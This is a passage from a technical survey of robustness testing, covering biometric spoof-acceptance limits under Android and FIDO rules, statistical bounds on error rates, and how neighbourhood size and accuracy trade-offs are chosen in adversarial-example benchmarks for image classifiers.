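A Class 2 sensor at its 20% limit allows three failed attempts before an extra check, which gives the attacker a 49% chance of getting in if attempts are independent. Class 3 sensors are exempt from that rule, and a more general Android Open Source Project rule allows them up to twenty failed attempts before the phone demands a PIN. At 7% per attempt, twenty attempts give a 77% chance, so the stronger class would be easier to break into. With five attempts the chance would be 30%. Real attempts are not independent, since a bad cast may fail every time and a good one may work at once, and a manufacturer may allow fewer than twenty. Even so, a limit of 7% per attempt provides little assurance unless the number of attempts is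 also fixed.

### The FIDO Alliance's levels

The FIDO Alliance certifies the sensors in sign-in devices at four levels (1, 1+, 2 and 2+). The plus levels require a larger accuracy test, and the level 2 certifications set a stricter spoof limit.

| | BioLevel 1 | BioLevel 1+ | BioLevel 2 | BioLevel 2+ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People in the accuracy test | 25 | 245 | 25 | 245 |
| False accepts | 1% | 0.01% | 1% | 0.01% |
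| False rejects | 7% | 5% | 7% | 5% |
| Spoof accepts, each type of fake | 15% | 15% | 7% | 7% |

At levels 1 and 2, the manufacturer must also document its own tests showing a false accept rate of at most 1 in 10,000 with at most 5% false rejects.

BioLevel 2 applies its 7% spoof limit to each of the fourteen types of fake separately, so a fake that works unusually well can't be averaged out, as it can under Android's rules. This makes BioLevel 2 stricter on such a fake than Android's Class 3, which also has a 7% limit. The two also calculate the spoof rate differently. Suppose that of 100 attempts with a fake, the phone gets no usable reading from 40, rejects 54 and opens for six. The FIDO Alliance counts the 40 as failed attacks, so its rate is 6% and the phone passes. The Android Open Source Project excludes them, so its rate is six out of 60, or 10%, and the phone fails.

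The FIDO Alliance has changed its limits several times. Its revision history records a false-reject limit of 3% in April 2017. In January 2018, spoof rates had to be under 20% for five of the six Level A types of fake and three of the four Level B types, and under 50% for every type. The August 2020 entry in the alliance's *FIDO Biometrics Requirements* (2020) reads "Change FRR to 5%, Change in PAD requirements to 7%", where FRR is the false reject rate and PAD is presentation attack detection, the detection of fakes. The alliance therefore demanded more robustness and allowed more everyday errors in the same revision. This would make sense if stricter spoof detection had made sensors reject more owners, but the entry gives no reason. In September 2021, the alliance brought back a looser spoof limit of 15% as a lower level.

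### One operating point for all three rates

All three rates depend on the cut-off. Raising it keeps out more strangers and more fakes, but it also locks out owners more often. A phone that rejected every attempt would have false accept and spoof accept rates of zero, so those two rates should be read alongside the false reject rate.

Suppose a phone has a strict and a lenient setting:

| Setting | False accepts | False rejects | Spoof accepts |
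|---|---|---|---|
| Strict | 1 in 50,000 | 12% | 5% |
| Lenient | 1 in 5,000 | 3% | 15% |

A manufacturer that could change the setting between tests might report false accepts of 1 in 50,000, false rejects of 3% and spoof accepts of 5%. Each figure would be true, but no phone would achieve all three at once. With either setting, the phone exceeds at least one Class 3 limit, if the recommended maximum of 10% for false rejects is counted as a limit.

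The FIDO Alliance requires the false accept, false reject and spoof accept rates to be measured at one operating point. The manufacturer chooses that point, which stays fixed while the laboratory measures false accepts and false rejects. It must also be fixed for the spoof test and correspond to the false accept rate that the manufacturer claims. The Android Open Source Project's guide is less explicit. For fingerprints it requires testers to enrol people with the same parameters as in the accuracy tests, and for all sensors it recommends testing the actual device. Testing a phone as sold would fix the operating point in practice, but the guide has no general rule that all three rates must be measured at the same one. Android does require an outside check of the results. According to *Biometric authentication vs. AI threats* by Fang, who works for a testing company, manufacturers need independent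 tests of the spoof accept rate and verification of the false accept and false reject rates.

### What a test result can prove

Android's guide recommends a margin of error of five percentage points at 95% confidence. A measured spoof accept rate of 7% may then mean a true rate anywhere from 2% to 12%. For this margin the guide lists 385 attempts per person, or about 32 hours of work for ten people. The usual formula for the number of attempts n, given a true rate p and a margin m, is

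n = 1.96² × p(1 − p) / m²

The guide's figure of 385 attempts assumes p = 50%, the value that needs the most attempts. At p = 7%, about 100 attempts give the same margin of error, which is also the smallest test the guide allows (ten people, ten attempts each). The range of 2–12% is therefore about right for the smallest test. With 385 independent attempts, it would narrow to 4.5–9.5%. Repeated attempts with the same fake are not really independent, so the true uncertainty is larger than either range implies.

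Android compares the measured rate of successful fakes with the limit, without a margin for sampling error. In a test of 100 attempts, a sensor with a true rate of 12% has about an 8% chance of passing by accepting seven fakes or fewer. The IDx-DR trial used a stricter rule, in which the whole confidence interval had to clear the threshold. The same rule applied to phones would allow only one or two successful fakes in 100.

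The FIDO Alliance allows for sampling error when it tests accuracy, but not when it tests resistance to fakes. For false accepts and false rejects, the upper end of a one-sided 80% confidence interval must be below the limit, so a sensor whose true error rate is exactly at the limit has only about a 20% chance of passing. In the alliance's simulation, a sensor could make at most 23 false accepts in 298,900 comparisons, or about 1 in 13,000, to meet a limit of 1 in 10,000. For fakes, the alliance considers only the measured rate. A laboratory makes 150 attempts with each type of fake, and up to ten may succeed. Under the 80% rule, the maximum would be seven.

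A sensor may also make no errors at all in a test, which doesn't show that its error rate is zero. If the true rate is p and the N trials are independent, the chance of seeing no errors is (1 − p)^N. The highest rate compatible with such a result at 95% confidence is the one that makes this chance 5%:

(1 − p)^N = 0.05

N × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3.00

For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so

p ≈ 3 / N

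If 300 trials produce no errors, the error rate is below about 1% with 95% confidence. At 80% confidence, the bound for N error-free trials is 1.61 / N, because the allowed chance of seeing no errors rises from 5% to 20% and ln 0.2 is −1.61.

This explains the alliance's figure of 245 people. Comparing each of them with every other gives 245 × 244 / 2 = 29,890 pairs, and 3 / 29,890 is almost exactly 1 in 10,000. Testing Android's limit of 1 in 50,000 by the same method would take about 550 people. The pairs aren't fully independent, since each person appears in 244 of them. When there are errors, the alliance accounts for this by resampling whole people as well as single attempts.

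The bound also settles a contradiction in the alliance's document, which gives BioLevel 2 a false-accept limit of 1% in the table of levels but 1 in 10,000 in a later passage. The test for BioLevel 2 has 25 people, who make 300 pairs, so even a perfect result shows only that the rate is below 0.54% at 80% confidence. That can support the 1% limit but not the limit of 1 in 10,000.

If no fake of a given type succeeds in the alliance's 150 attempts, the spoof accept rate for that type is below 2% at 95% confidence. Showing a rate below 1% takes about 300 attempts per type with no successes, so meeting the critics' figure would require a bigger test as well as a better sensor. The bound holds only for the fakes on the list, because a laboratory can't draw a representative sample of all the fakes attackers might invent, the way it can choose representative users for an accuracy test.

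### Adding false rejects to spoof accepts

The 2023 edition of the ISO/IEC standard introduced a measure that combines security and convenience, the relative impostor attack presentation accept rate, or RIAPAR. Busch (2024), in *Presentation Attack Detection*, who convenes one of the ISO working groups on biometrics, writes it as a sum at one cut-off τ:

RIAPAR(τ) = spoof accept rate(τ) + false reject rate(τ)

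ID R&D, a company that sells spoof detection, welcomes RIAPAR because it shows buyers how a system performs at both rejecting spoofs and accepting owners. A system can't get a good score by rejecting everyone. A phone that never opens has a spoof accept rate of 0% but a false reject rate of 100%, so its RIAPAR is 100%, the same as for a phone that opens for every owner and every fake.

RIAPAR adds the spoof accept rate to the false reject rate, so it treats one percentage point of either as equally bad. A phone with 7% spoof accepts and 3% false rejects has a RIAPAR of 10%, and so does one with 1% and 9%. Suppose the owner unlocks the phone 50 times a day, or 18,250 times a year, and has a 1% chance each year of facing a single attempt with a fake fingerprint or face. The second phone would falsely reject the owner 1,095 more times a year and prevent 0.0006 break-ins, which is about 1.8 million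 extra false rejects for each break-in prevented. If each false reject wastes two seconds, those rejects waste about 1,000 hours.

The two phones are equally good only for someone who thinks a break-in is that bad. An ordinary user may prefer the first, while a journalist whose sources are at risk may prefer the second. The right weights depend on how often attacks happen and how much harm they do, as in the comparison of missed cases with needless referrals, and RIAPAR includes neither.

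Setting separate limits for spoof accepts and false rejects also involves a judgement, that no amount of extra security can make up for too many false rejects. A phone with 6% spoof accepts and 4% false rejects passes the FIDO Alliance's strictest level if the test is large enough, while one with 1% and 9% fails, although both have a RIAPAR (the sum of the two rates) of 10%.

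## Choosing the neighbourhood size for image-classification benchmarks

Researchers who test image classifiers can measure how far an altered picture is from the original and set a limit, ε, but they need a reason to choose one limit over another. On CIFAR-10, the usual ℓ∞ limit is 8/255, which lets each colour value change by up to eight brightness steps in either direction. On ImageNet, which has larger photographs and many more classes, the usual limit is 4/255.

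### How 8/255 became the standard

Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018) recount in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* that researchers proposed testing within a fixed distance of the original picture as a toy problem, hoping that its solution would carry over to harder ones. The test was easy to score because nobody had to relabel the altered pictures. If the limit is too small to change what a picture shows, an altered picture of a frog still shows a frog, and a program can check the model's answer against the original label.

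Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, used adversarial training with ε = 8/255 on CIFAR-10 and ε = 0.3 on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits with brightness on a scale from 0 to 1. Under their strongest attacks, the CIFAR-10 model was 46% accurate and the MNIST model 89%. They wanted the neighbourhood to contain pictures that look alike to a person, which is a reason to choose a small ε but not to prefer 8/255 to 6/255 or 10/255. They released their models, and other researchers regularly tried new attacks on them.

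The size of 0.3 used for MNIST may partly reflect the limits of the training method. *Attacking the Madry Defense Model with L1-based Adversarial Examples* (2017) describes an attempt to retrain the MNIST model at every size from 0.1 to 1.0 in steps of 0.1. Retraining failed at every size above 0.3, where the distortion is plainly visible. This experiment came after the choice of 0.3, so it is only weak evidence of the reason for that choice.

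Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2020) then fixed the sizes in *RobustBench*, a public leaderboard that ranked models at 8/255 on CIFAR-10 and 4/255 on ImageNet. They took these sizes from earlier papers and explained that researchers had chosen them so that the true label should stay the same. The size used on ImageNet had been less settled. Balaji, Goldstein and Hoffman (2019), in *Instance adaptive adversarial training*, followed earlier work in training at 16/255, four times the size the leaderboard adopted.

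Results at different sizes are hard to compare, so a shared size is useful, but any shared size would solve this problem. Risse, Göpfert and Göpfert (2020), in *How to compare adversarial robustness of classifiers from a global perspective*, knew of no published reasons for the particular sizes in use.

### One size or the whole curve

Risse and colleagues looked at 22 papers on adversarial robustness from three leading machine-learning conferences in 2019 and 2020. Twelve gave results for a single neighbourhood size ε, five for a few sizes, and five for a wide range.

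A robustness curve plots a model's robust accuracy against the neighbourhood size ε. Two models' curves can cross, in which case the better model depends on ε, and testing at a single size would miss this. Risse and colleagues attacked five small CIFAR-10 networks trained in different ways. The table shows the networks' robust accuracy, calculated from their error rates.

| Training method | ε = 1/255 | ε = 4/255 | ε = 8/255 |
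|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 40% | 1% | 0% |
| Adversarial training | 62% | 32% | 8% |
| Training for provable robustness | 57% | 43% | 27% |
| Adversarial training with a wide-margin penalty | 58% | 37% | 16% |
| Wide-margin penalty for several distances | 46% | 26% | 9% |

Adversarial training scores highest at a neighbourhood size of 1/255. At 4/255 it is 11 points behind training for provable robustness, and at 8/255 it is the worst of the four robust methods. If the scores of these two methods change linearly between 1/255 and 4/255, they are equal at about 2/255. For these five networks, the method that looks best therefore depends on whether a paper reports only 1/255 or only 8/255, though the ranking might differ for larger networks.

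Adding one or two more sizes is of limited help, because the ranking of two classifiers can change from one size to the next. Risse and colleagues prove that data and two classifiers could be constructed so that one classifier is more robust at 2/255 and 6/255 and the other at 4/255 and 8/255, and that the same is possible for any other finite choice of sizes. Developers can also tune their models to a fixed size. The robustness curve of one MNIST model bends at about 0.1, the size used in its training, which may mean that training moved failures to just beyond that size.

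A tester can also build the curve from each input's critical size, the largest change it provably withstands. Bosman and colleagues estimated critical sizes for 12 MNIST networks and found that 11 fitted a log-normal distribution, in which most inputs tolerate only small changes and a few tolerate much larger ones. Knowing that a network fits this distribution would let a tester estimate its whole curve from a modest sample. However, most of the adversarially trained networks did not fit it, and these are the ones a deployer worried about attacks would consider. Exact proofs were also too slow to give dependable curves for the more complex CIFAR-10 networks.

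Drawing the curve with attacks takes less computation. Scionis, Melis and colleagues (*Adversarial Frontiers*, July 2026) run several attacks that each look for the smallest change that makes a model fail on a given picture, instead of testing whether any change within a preset ε does so. They keep the smallest successful change for each picture. Like any result from attacks, the curve is an upper bound on the true one. At the standard ℓ∞ sizes, on 13 models not used for tuning, their method gave robust accuracies only 0.2 points higher on average than the leaderboard's own attacks.

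Model rankings changed with ε. When Scionis and colleagues ran the leaderboard's attacks at ten sizes, 17 of 20 CIFAR-10 models moved by five or more places under ℓ2, and all ten ImageNet models moved by at least two under ℓ∞. Some of this movement may be due to chance, because each test used only 1,000 images and several models were nearly tied. They saw only one pair of models, on ImageNet, swap places at sizes above the standard ℓ∞ one.

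One index avoids the need to choose a single ε. It is the area under a model's curve of robust accuracy against ε, divided by the area for an imaginary model that does as well on each image as the best real model for that image. The CIFAR-10 model that ranks first on this index under ℓ∞ ranks only third at ε = 8/255, where its robust accuracy is 66.7% and the top two models reach 67.9% and 67.8%, so its curve must be above each of theirs at some other ε.

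The area under a robustness curve equals the average size of the smallest change that makes the model fail, counting zero for pictures it already gets wrong. This average can mislead because one input can raise it a lot. In the ten-input example used earlier to explain critical sizes, the sizes add up to 0.57, an average of 0.057, and one input supplies 0.20 of that total. The area also increases when a model withstands changes so large that they may turn the picture into something else. Ranking models by area therefore still involves a decision about which sizes matter, because it treats all of them as equally important.

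### Half the distance between classes

One proposed rule is to keep the neighbourhood size ε below half the distance between the two closest pictures of different classes. Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020), in *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*, prove that a model can then be both perfectly accurate and perfectly robust. Suppose pictures of different classes are always at least 2r apart, and a picture of a cat is changed by less than r. The changed picture is less than r from a cat and more than r from every picture of anything else, so a classifier that knew all the possible pictures and chose the class of the nearest one would still answer "cat". If ε is more than half the distance, no model can be both perfectly accurate and perfectly robust, because the picture midway between the closest pair is in both neighbourhoods and would need two different labels.

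Yang and colleagues measured the ℓ∞ distances in four datasets after removing a few duplicates and very noisy images. The four include SVHN, which consists of photographed house numbers, and Restricted ImageNet, which covers some of ImageNet's classes.

| Dataset | Usual ε, according to Yang and colleagues | Closest pair within the training set | Closest pair of a test and a training picture | Half the smaller distance |
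|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.1 | 0.737 | 0.812 | 0.369 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.031 | 0.212 | 0.220 | 0.106 |
| SVHN | 0.031 | 0.094 | 0.110 | 0.047 |
| Restricted ImageNet | 0.005 | 0.180 | 0.224 | 0.090 |

On CIFAR-10 the rule allows any size up to 0.106, or about 27/255. The usual 8/255 is well within that limit, but so is 20/255, so the rule doesn't determine which size to choose below the limit. The limit also varies a good deal between datasets. Risse and colleagues found two images of German traffic signs from different classes only 0.07 apart, which puts the limit for that dataset at about 9/255.

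The rule's more serious weakness is that it depends on which images the dataset happens to contain. It assumes that a change of less than half the distance doesn't alter an image's true class, which is false on MNIST.

### Stopping where the true label changes

Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020), in *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, tried to turn handwritten digits into different digits while staying within the usual limits on how much an image may change. For each digit, their program searched for the nearest example of another digit, allowing for small rotations and shifts, and used it as a guide. One team member also altered digits by hand in an image editor. Forty people labelled the altered digits, mixed with untouched ones. An alteration counted as successful if at least 70% agreed on a new label.

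At ε = 0.3, the size Mądry and colleagues used, the program succeeded on 21% of digits and the hand edits on 26%. At ε = 0.4, the program succeeded on 37% and the hand edits on 88%. Half the distance between classes on MNIST is 0.369, so 0.3 would have satisfied the separation rule.

When the neighbourhood is large enough to include images that people would label differently, a model can get a high robustness score by being wrong. The usual definition of robust accuracy counts the original label as the right answer, so if a picture of a 3 is changed into a 5, the model is scored as correct for still calling it a 3. One team proved, correctly, that its model kept the original label on at least 87% of test digits for every change up to 0.4. When Tramèr and colleagues gave that model the 100 digits altered by their program, it kept the original label on 96% of them but agreed with human labellers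 on only 63%. On the digits edited by hand, it agreed with the labellers 12% of the time.

Their proposed remedy is to choose bounds more carefully, and their definitions suggest how. For each input x, let ε*(x) be the size of the smallest change that gives it a different true label. A neighbourhood size is safe for that input only if

ε < ε*(x)

No formula gives ε*(x), because people decide what the true label is. A better distance measure would not remove this difficulty. Tramèr and colleagues prove that building one that always puts pictures of the same class closer together than pictures of different classes is as hard as building a perfect classifier. In one of their examples, replacing the goldfinch in a photograph with a pineapple changes the image by an ℓ2 distance of 19, and so does adding random noise that a viewer would hardly notice.

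In earlier work on photographs, ℓ∞ changes of 25/255 reliably fooled human labellers on CIFAR-10, and a change of 16/255 made an ImageNet cat look like a shower curtain. The standard sizes for these datasets are about a third and a quarter of those values, respectively. The leaderboard's justification for its sizes, that they should leave the true label unchanged, is therefore reasonable for most pictures.

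A neighbourhood can contain images for which a person could accept a different label from the original's. In *False Positives in Robustness Checking of Neural Networks*, Afzal, Gupta and colleagues (2025) used a verifier, a program that either proves a network robust at an input or finds a counterexample. They set ε to 0.03, just under 8/255, and inspected the counterexamples for one CIFAR-10 network and one MNIST network. In 35 of 615 cases on CIFAR-10 (6%) and 79 of 695 on MNIST (11%), a person could accept the network's new answer. These percentages come from the paper's counts. Its summary gives 12.86% for MNIST, which does not match them.

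Some of the original digits were ambiguous, such as a 0 that also looks like a 6. For a picture like that, ε*(x) is close to zero, so a rule that no true label may ever change would leave almost no neighbourhood to test. A workable rule would have to let the true label change for some share of pictures, say 1%, and somebody would have to choose that share.

It would also need many human judgements. Afzal and colleagues tried to replace the human judge with a vote among other neural networks. For the MNIST network, 48 counterexamples were classified as harmless by the vote, but 13 of them were real errors. The vote also missed 44 that people would have judged harmless. Experiments on human vision are a more direct source of limits.

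### Aiming for a set attack success rate

Gerlach, Anastacio and Hoos (2025), in *On the Efficiency of Training Robust Decision Trees*, let a model determine the size. They work with tables of data, such as credit records, instead of pictures. They train an ordinary random forest, a model that combines many decision trees, and search for the ε at which attacks defeat it on 10% of the inputs it had classified correctly:

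1 − robust accuracy(ε) / clean accuracy = 0.10

If clean accuracy is 90%, the search ends at the neighbourhood size where robust accuracy is 81%, a loss of one tenth. All the other models are then tested at that size. This low rate was chosen partly because a detector would probably notice larger changes.

The objection is that this fits the test to the model's weakness. A fragile baseline fails under tiny changes, so it produces a tiny ε and an easy test. In the team's own results on the larger datasets, deeper trees led to smaller values of ε, even though the attacker and the meaning of the data had not changed.

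Applied to CIFAR-10, the rule gives an absurdly small neighbourhood. The ordinarily trained network in the comparison by Risse and colleagues had a robust accuracy of just 40% at 1/255. Unless its clean accuracy was below 45%, which would be very poor, the success-rate target would be met at less than 1/255, the smallest change an ordinary image file can store.

The rule uses one baseline for all the models, so none gets an easier test, and it avoids neighbourhood sizes at which every model passes or every model fails. These are good properties in a research comparison, but a deployer can't use the resulting ε to judge what an attacker can do.

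### Whether the neighbourhoods of different classes overlap

Balaji and colleagues say that at commonly used sizes the neighbourhoods of different classes overlap. They show a CIFAR-10 bird whose neighbourhood, at 8/255, contains pictures of deer. Yang and colleagues found no two CIFAR-10 training pictures of different classes closer than 0.212, or 54/255, so the neighbourhoods of those pictures cannot overlap between classes at 8/255. The two claims are compatible because they are about different sets of pictures.

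The table gives distances between photographs in the dataset, whereas the deer are pictures that could exist but are not in the training set. Balaji and colleagues worry that such pictures could appear at test time. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that their measurements do not imply perfect accuracy and robustness on the whole population of images, and suggest that close pairs are too rare to turn up in the test sets.

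The measured distances are large partly because benchmark collections are tidy, with few dogs that look like cats. They are also large because the ℓ∞ distance between two pictures is the largest difference at any of 3,072 values, and two unrelated photographs are almost certain to differ greatly in at least one. A large distance is therefore little guide to how small a change would make a bird look like a deer. The smallest distance also shrinks as the collection grows. Risse and colleagues found a minimum of 0.27 among 10,000 CIFAR-10 pictures, while Yang and colleagues found 0.212 in the full training set of 50,000.

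So a model could in principle score 100% on the CIFAR-10 files at 8/255 and still be wrong about some of the pictures inside those neighbourhoods. The number of such pictures is uncertain, because Balaji and colleagues give examples rather than a count, and the 6% from the inspected counterexamples is a share of one network's failures, not of all pictures. Their solution was to give each training picture its own ε, which grows when an attack on the picture fails and shrinks when one succeeds. The pictures that ended up with a small ε were often ones people would also find ambiguous. But these values are set by the model's failures, so they are open to the same objection as a target success rate.

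### Attackers who do not need small changes

All of these rules assume that a small change to the pixels is the right thing to defend against. In 2018, Gilmer and colleagues looked for a real product or service whose attackers would have to make changes too small to notice, and they found no convincing example. People who illegally stream pay-per-view boxing crop the picture or film a television screen, and their viewers put up with it. Spammers compose their images from scratch. A thief with a stolen phone can show its camera anything. An attacker who wants self-driving cars to miss a stop sign can knock it over and doesn't need to alter it subtly, although researchers often use that kind of alteration to motivate their work.

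Some changes that leave an image legible are too large to cover usefully by increasing ε. Gilmer and colleagues tested the MNIST defence that Mądry and colleagues had trained at ε = 0.3, altering only the background around each digit. Every digit stayed legible, but robust accuracy fell to 0%. A neighbourhood large enough to include these changes would also have included images of other digits. Drawing a random line across the image also caused errors, and half the time one appeared within about six tries.

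An attacker may be able to fool a model without altering any pictures, by submitting ordinary ones until the model gets one wrong. A defence that lowers clean accuracy makes this easier. In one comparison by Balaji and colleagues, adversarial training raised a network's error on unaltered CIFAR-10 pictures from about 6% to 17%, which would cut the average number of tries from 17 to six.

Ian Goodfellow, who co-wrote the critique and had helped propose the original toy problem, disagreed with his co-authors on this point. He argued that the number of errors matters less to security than how easily an attacker can find and repeat them, so a flaw that a simple recipe exploits almost every time is worse than a larger number of scattered mistakes. He would settle the trade-off by estimating how often attackers will appear. In an example that the paper reproduces, one defended model is better than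 an undefended one only if attackers using small pixel changes are present at least 7.1% of the time. Another defended model is not the best choice at any rate of attack.

Croce and colleagues respond to the wider critique by saying that robustness to small changes is "necessary but not sufficient". The argument that it is necessary is sound, because an attacker who may make large changes can usually make small ones too, so a model that fails at 8/255 also fails against anyone with more freedom. They add that training for small changes has had other benefits, including robustness to some kinds of change it did not cover.

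The argument depends on the attacker being able to make such small changes. A pirate who edits a video file can set every pixel, but someone putting stickers on a road sign cannot, so a test at 8/255 for the sign includes many pictures that no attacker could produce. Passing the minimum may also not help with the larger problem, as the altered MNIST backgrounds showed. A minimum requirement is a reason to keep ε small, where true labels don't change and little clean accuracy is lost, but it gives a deployer no reason to prefer 8/255 to 4/255.

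## What robustness costs in accuracy on image benchmarks

Training a model to stay correct under small changes to an image usually makes it less accurate on unaltered images. Researchers disagree about why. If accuracy and robustness are incompatible because of the images, deployers who want robustness will always have to give up some accuracy. If the cause is how models are trained, better methods or more data could reduce the loss, perhaps to zero.

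### A task where accuracy and robustness conflict

Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2018), in *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy*, proved that robustness and accuracy conflict in a task they invented. The task has two equally common classes, +1 and −1, and each input consists of one strong feature and many weak ones. The strong feature equals the correct class 95% of the time and the other class otherwise. Each weak feature is a random number with a standard deviation of 1 and a mean shifted slightly from 0 towards the correct class. For example, there could be 900 weak features with a shift of 0.1.

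A single weak feature is almost useless, since its sign matches the class only 54% of the time. The average of all 900 is far better because most of the noise cancels out. For an input of class +1, this average has a mean of 0.1 and a standard deviation of 1/√900, or about 0.033. It has the wrong sign only if it falls three standard deviations below its mean. With Z for a standard normal variable,

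clean accuracy = P[ Z > −3 ] ≈ 99.9%

Now let an attacker change every feature by up to 0.2. Moving each weak feature by 0.2 towards the wrong class turns its mean from 0.1 into −0.1, and the same model collapses:

robust accuracy = P[ Z > 3 ] ≈ 0.1%

The attacker cannot flip the sign of the strong feature, because its value is +1 or −1 and the attacker can change it by only 0.2. A model that uses only the strong feature therefore has 95% accuracy on both clean and attacked inputs.

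Tsipras and colleagues prove that no model can have the best of both. Let p be how often the strong feature is right. If a model's clean accuracy is at least 1 − δ, and the attacker can change each feature by at least twice the weak features' shift, then

robust accuracy ≤ δ × p / (1 − p)

For p = 0.95, the limit on robust accuracy is 19δ, where δ is the clean error rate. A model with 99% clean accuracy can therefore have at most 19% robust accuracy, and one with 96% clean accuracy can have at most 76%.

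The factor of 19 comes from inputs on which the strong feature points to one class and the weak features point to the other. In ordinary data this happens mainly when the strong feature is wrong, on about 5% of inputs, and the model should follow the weak features. Under attack it happens on about 95% of inputs, and the model should follow the strong feature. The two kinds of input look the same, so the model has to treat them alike. For each ordinary input it gets wrong by following the strong feature, it can get up to 19 attacked inputs right.

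This limit applies to any classifier, however much data it learns from. It depends on the attacker's strength. If the attacker could change each feature by only 0.05, the weak features' mean would fall from 0.1 to 0.05, and their average would still give the right answer about 93% of the time.

The proof shows that such tasks exist, but not that recognising photographs is one of them. Tsipras and colleagues looked for the same pattern in handwritten digits. An ordinary linear model gave some weight even to pixels barely related to the label, while a robust one ignored them. When they trained ordinary models on more and more of the weakly related pixels, clean accuracy rose and robustness fell. People recognise photographs accurately and small changes rarely fool them, which suggests that a model could be both accurate and robust. Tsipras and colleagues reply that models are more accurate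 than people on some benchmarks, possibly because they use fragile clues that people ignore, and that robust training would stop them from using those clues.

### Limited data and imperfect training

Yang and colleagues argue that real images don't fit the synthetic task. Noise makes that task's two classes overlap, whereas the classes in benchmark datasets are far enough apart for a perfectly accurate and robust model to exist. Their proof doesn't show how to find such a model, so they also examined what goes wrong in training.

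One adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network correctly classified 99.8% of its training images, and 93% of them under attack. On test images, it scored 83.5% and 43.5%, so most of its robustness didn't carry over to new images. Yang and colleagues then added dropout, which switches off random parts of a network during training so that it relies less on memorised details. On SVHN, a dataset of house numbers, dropout raised one robust network's clean accuracy from 91.9% to 94.1% and its robust accuracy from 54.4% to 62.4%. An ordinary network also gained a little from dropout, so the gap in clean accuracy between the two narrowed from 4.0 points to 2.6. The gains on CIFAR-10 were smaller, and robust accuracy dropped slightly for two of the training methods. Part of the accuracy lost to robustness is therefore due to poor training, but these experiments can't show that all of it is.

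Another explanation is a shortage of data. In *Understanding and Mitigating the Tradeoff Between Robustness and Accuracy*, Raghunathan, Xie and colleagues (2020) ask why adversarial training can make a model worse on ordinary pictures, even though the altered pictures it adds are correctly labelled. A small case of their linear example shows how this can happen.

Suppose the right answer always equals the first of two numbers, a and b. The model predicts w₁a + w₂b, so the correct weights are 1 and 0. Training chooses the smallest weights that fit the examples, and before any informative example both weights are 0. Now add one correct example, with a = 1, b = 1 and the answer 1. The smallest weights that fit it are 0.5 and 0.5. The first weight has moved closer to the truth and the second has moved away from it. If a and b vary independently around zero, with a variance of 1 for a and 9 for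 b, the average squared error goes from

1² × 1 + 0² × 9 = 1

to

0.5² × 1 + 0.5² × 9 = 2.5

A second example with a different mix of a and b would fix both weights, so the harm comes from having too few examples.

If the same holds for photographs, the drop in accuracy should shrink as the training set grows. Raghunathan and colleagues found that it did on CIFAR-10. Tsipras and colleagues had earlier found nearly the opposite. In their experiments, adversarial training improved clean accuracy when there were few training images, most clearly on handwritten digits, and reduced it when there were many. The two findings may be parts of the same curve. Raghunathan and colleagues cite a theoretical analysis by Min and colleagues in which, for a weak enough attacker, the drop in accuracy first grows with the amount of data and then shrinks to zero.

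Labelled pictures are expensive, so Raghunathan and colleagues tested robust self-training. An ordinary model learned from the labelled pictures and then labelled 500,000 new ones. A second model trained adversarially on both sets, and the researchers measured its robust accuracy at 8/255.

| Training on CIFAR-10 | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 95.2% | 0.8% |
| Adversarial | 87.3% | 45.8% |
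| Ordinary, with the extra pictures | 96.4% | 0.3% |
| Adversarial, with the extra pictures | 91.8% | 58.5% |

The accuracy loss falls from 7.9 points to 4.6 if both models are trained on the extra images. Raghunathan and colleagues prove that the method removes the loss, but only for a noiseless linear prediction task with unlimited unlabelled data.

They also tested rotations of up to 30 degrees combined with shifts of up to about a tenth of the picture's width. Training on the worst of ten random rotations and shifts raised clean accuracy from 94.6% to 95.0%, and robust accuracy from 0.2% to 73.9%. How much accuracy a deployer must give up therefore depends on the kind of change the model must withstand.

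### How far robustness moves the best boundary

A mathematical result from October 2026 limits the damage that robustness can do when neither the data nor the model is the bottleneck. Morris, Murray and Stinson (2026), in *On the Tradeoff Between Robustness and Geometric Accuracy in Adversarial Training*, compare two ideal classifiers for a task with two classes. One makes the fewest errors on ordinary inputs, and the other makes the fewest errors against an attacker with neighbourhood size ε. Each has a boundary where its answer changes from one class to the other. Within any bounded region, the distance between the two boundaries is at most

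C × √ε if the first boundary may have corners

C × ε if the first boundary is smooth

where C is a constant that depends on the task. Cutting ε to a quarter therefore halves the first limit and divides the second by four.

"Geometric accuracy" here means how close the boundaries are, not the share of right answers. If many inputs lie close to the boundary, moving it slightly changes many answers. The constant also has no known value for photographs, so the theorem does not give the number of points of accuracy a model should lose for robustness within a neighbourhood of 8/255.

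The new theorem doesn't contradict Tsipras and colleagues either, because it requires inputs whose probabilities vary continuously, and the strong feature in their invented task takes only two values. The limit of 19δ covers flexible classifiers too, although Morris and colleagues describe the earlier conflict as one that affects linear classifiers and present flexible classifiers as the way to avoid it.

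Morris and colleagues extend the result to finite data, but their guarantee requires a number of examples that grows roughly as (1/ε)^(kd), where d is the number of input values and k is between 1.5 and 3. For a small colour picture with 3,072 values and ε = 0.03, even k = 1.5 gives a number with about 7,000 digits. The guarantee may hold with far fewer examples, but nobody can rely on it when training an image classifier.

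### The price in 186 published models

These theories leave open how much accuracy robust models give up in practice. Papers on robust models usually report clean and robust accuracy, but not how accurate an ordinary model would have been. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) makes that comparison for all 186 models on the four tracks of the RobustBench leaderboard. It compares each one with the best and the median ordinary model on public accuracy rankings, the best ordinary model available in the year the robust model came out, and an ordinary model with the same network architecture. The table shows how many points less accurate the robust models were on average.

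| Test | Models | Gap to the best ordinary model | Gap to the median ordinary model | Gap to the same or a similar architecture | Gap to exactly the same architecture |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ℓ∞ 8/255 | 98 | 12.0 | 11.4 | 7.6 | 7.9 |
| CIFAR-10, ℓ2 0.5 | 20 | 7.7 | 7.1 | 3.5 | 4.0 |
| CIFAR-100, ℓ∞ 8/255 | 38 | 29.5 | 24.3 | 17.5 | 14.0 |
| ImageNet, ℓ∞ 4/255 | 30 | 17.9 | 9.5 | 8.5 | 8.5 |

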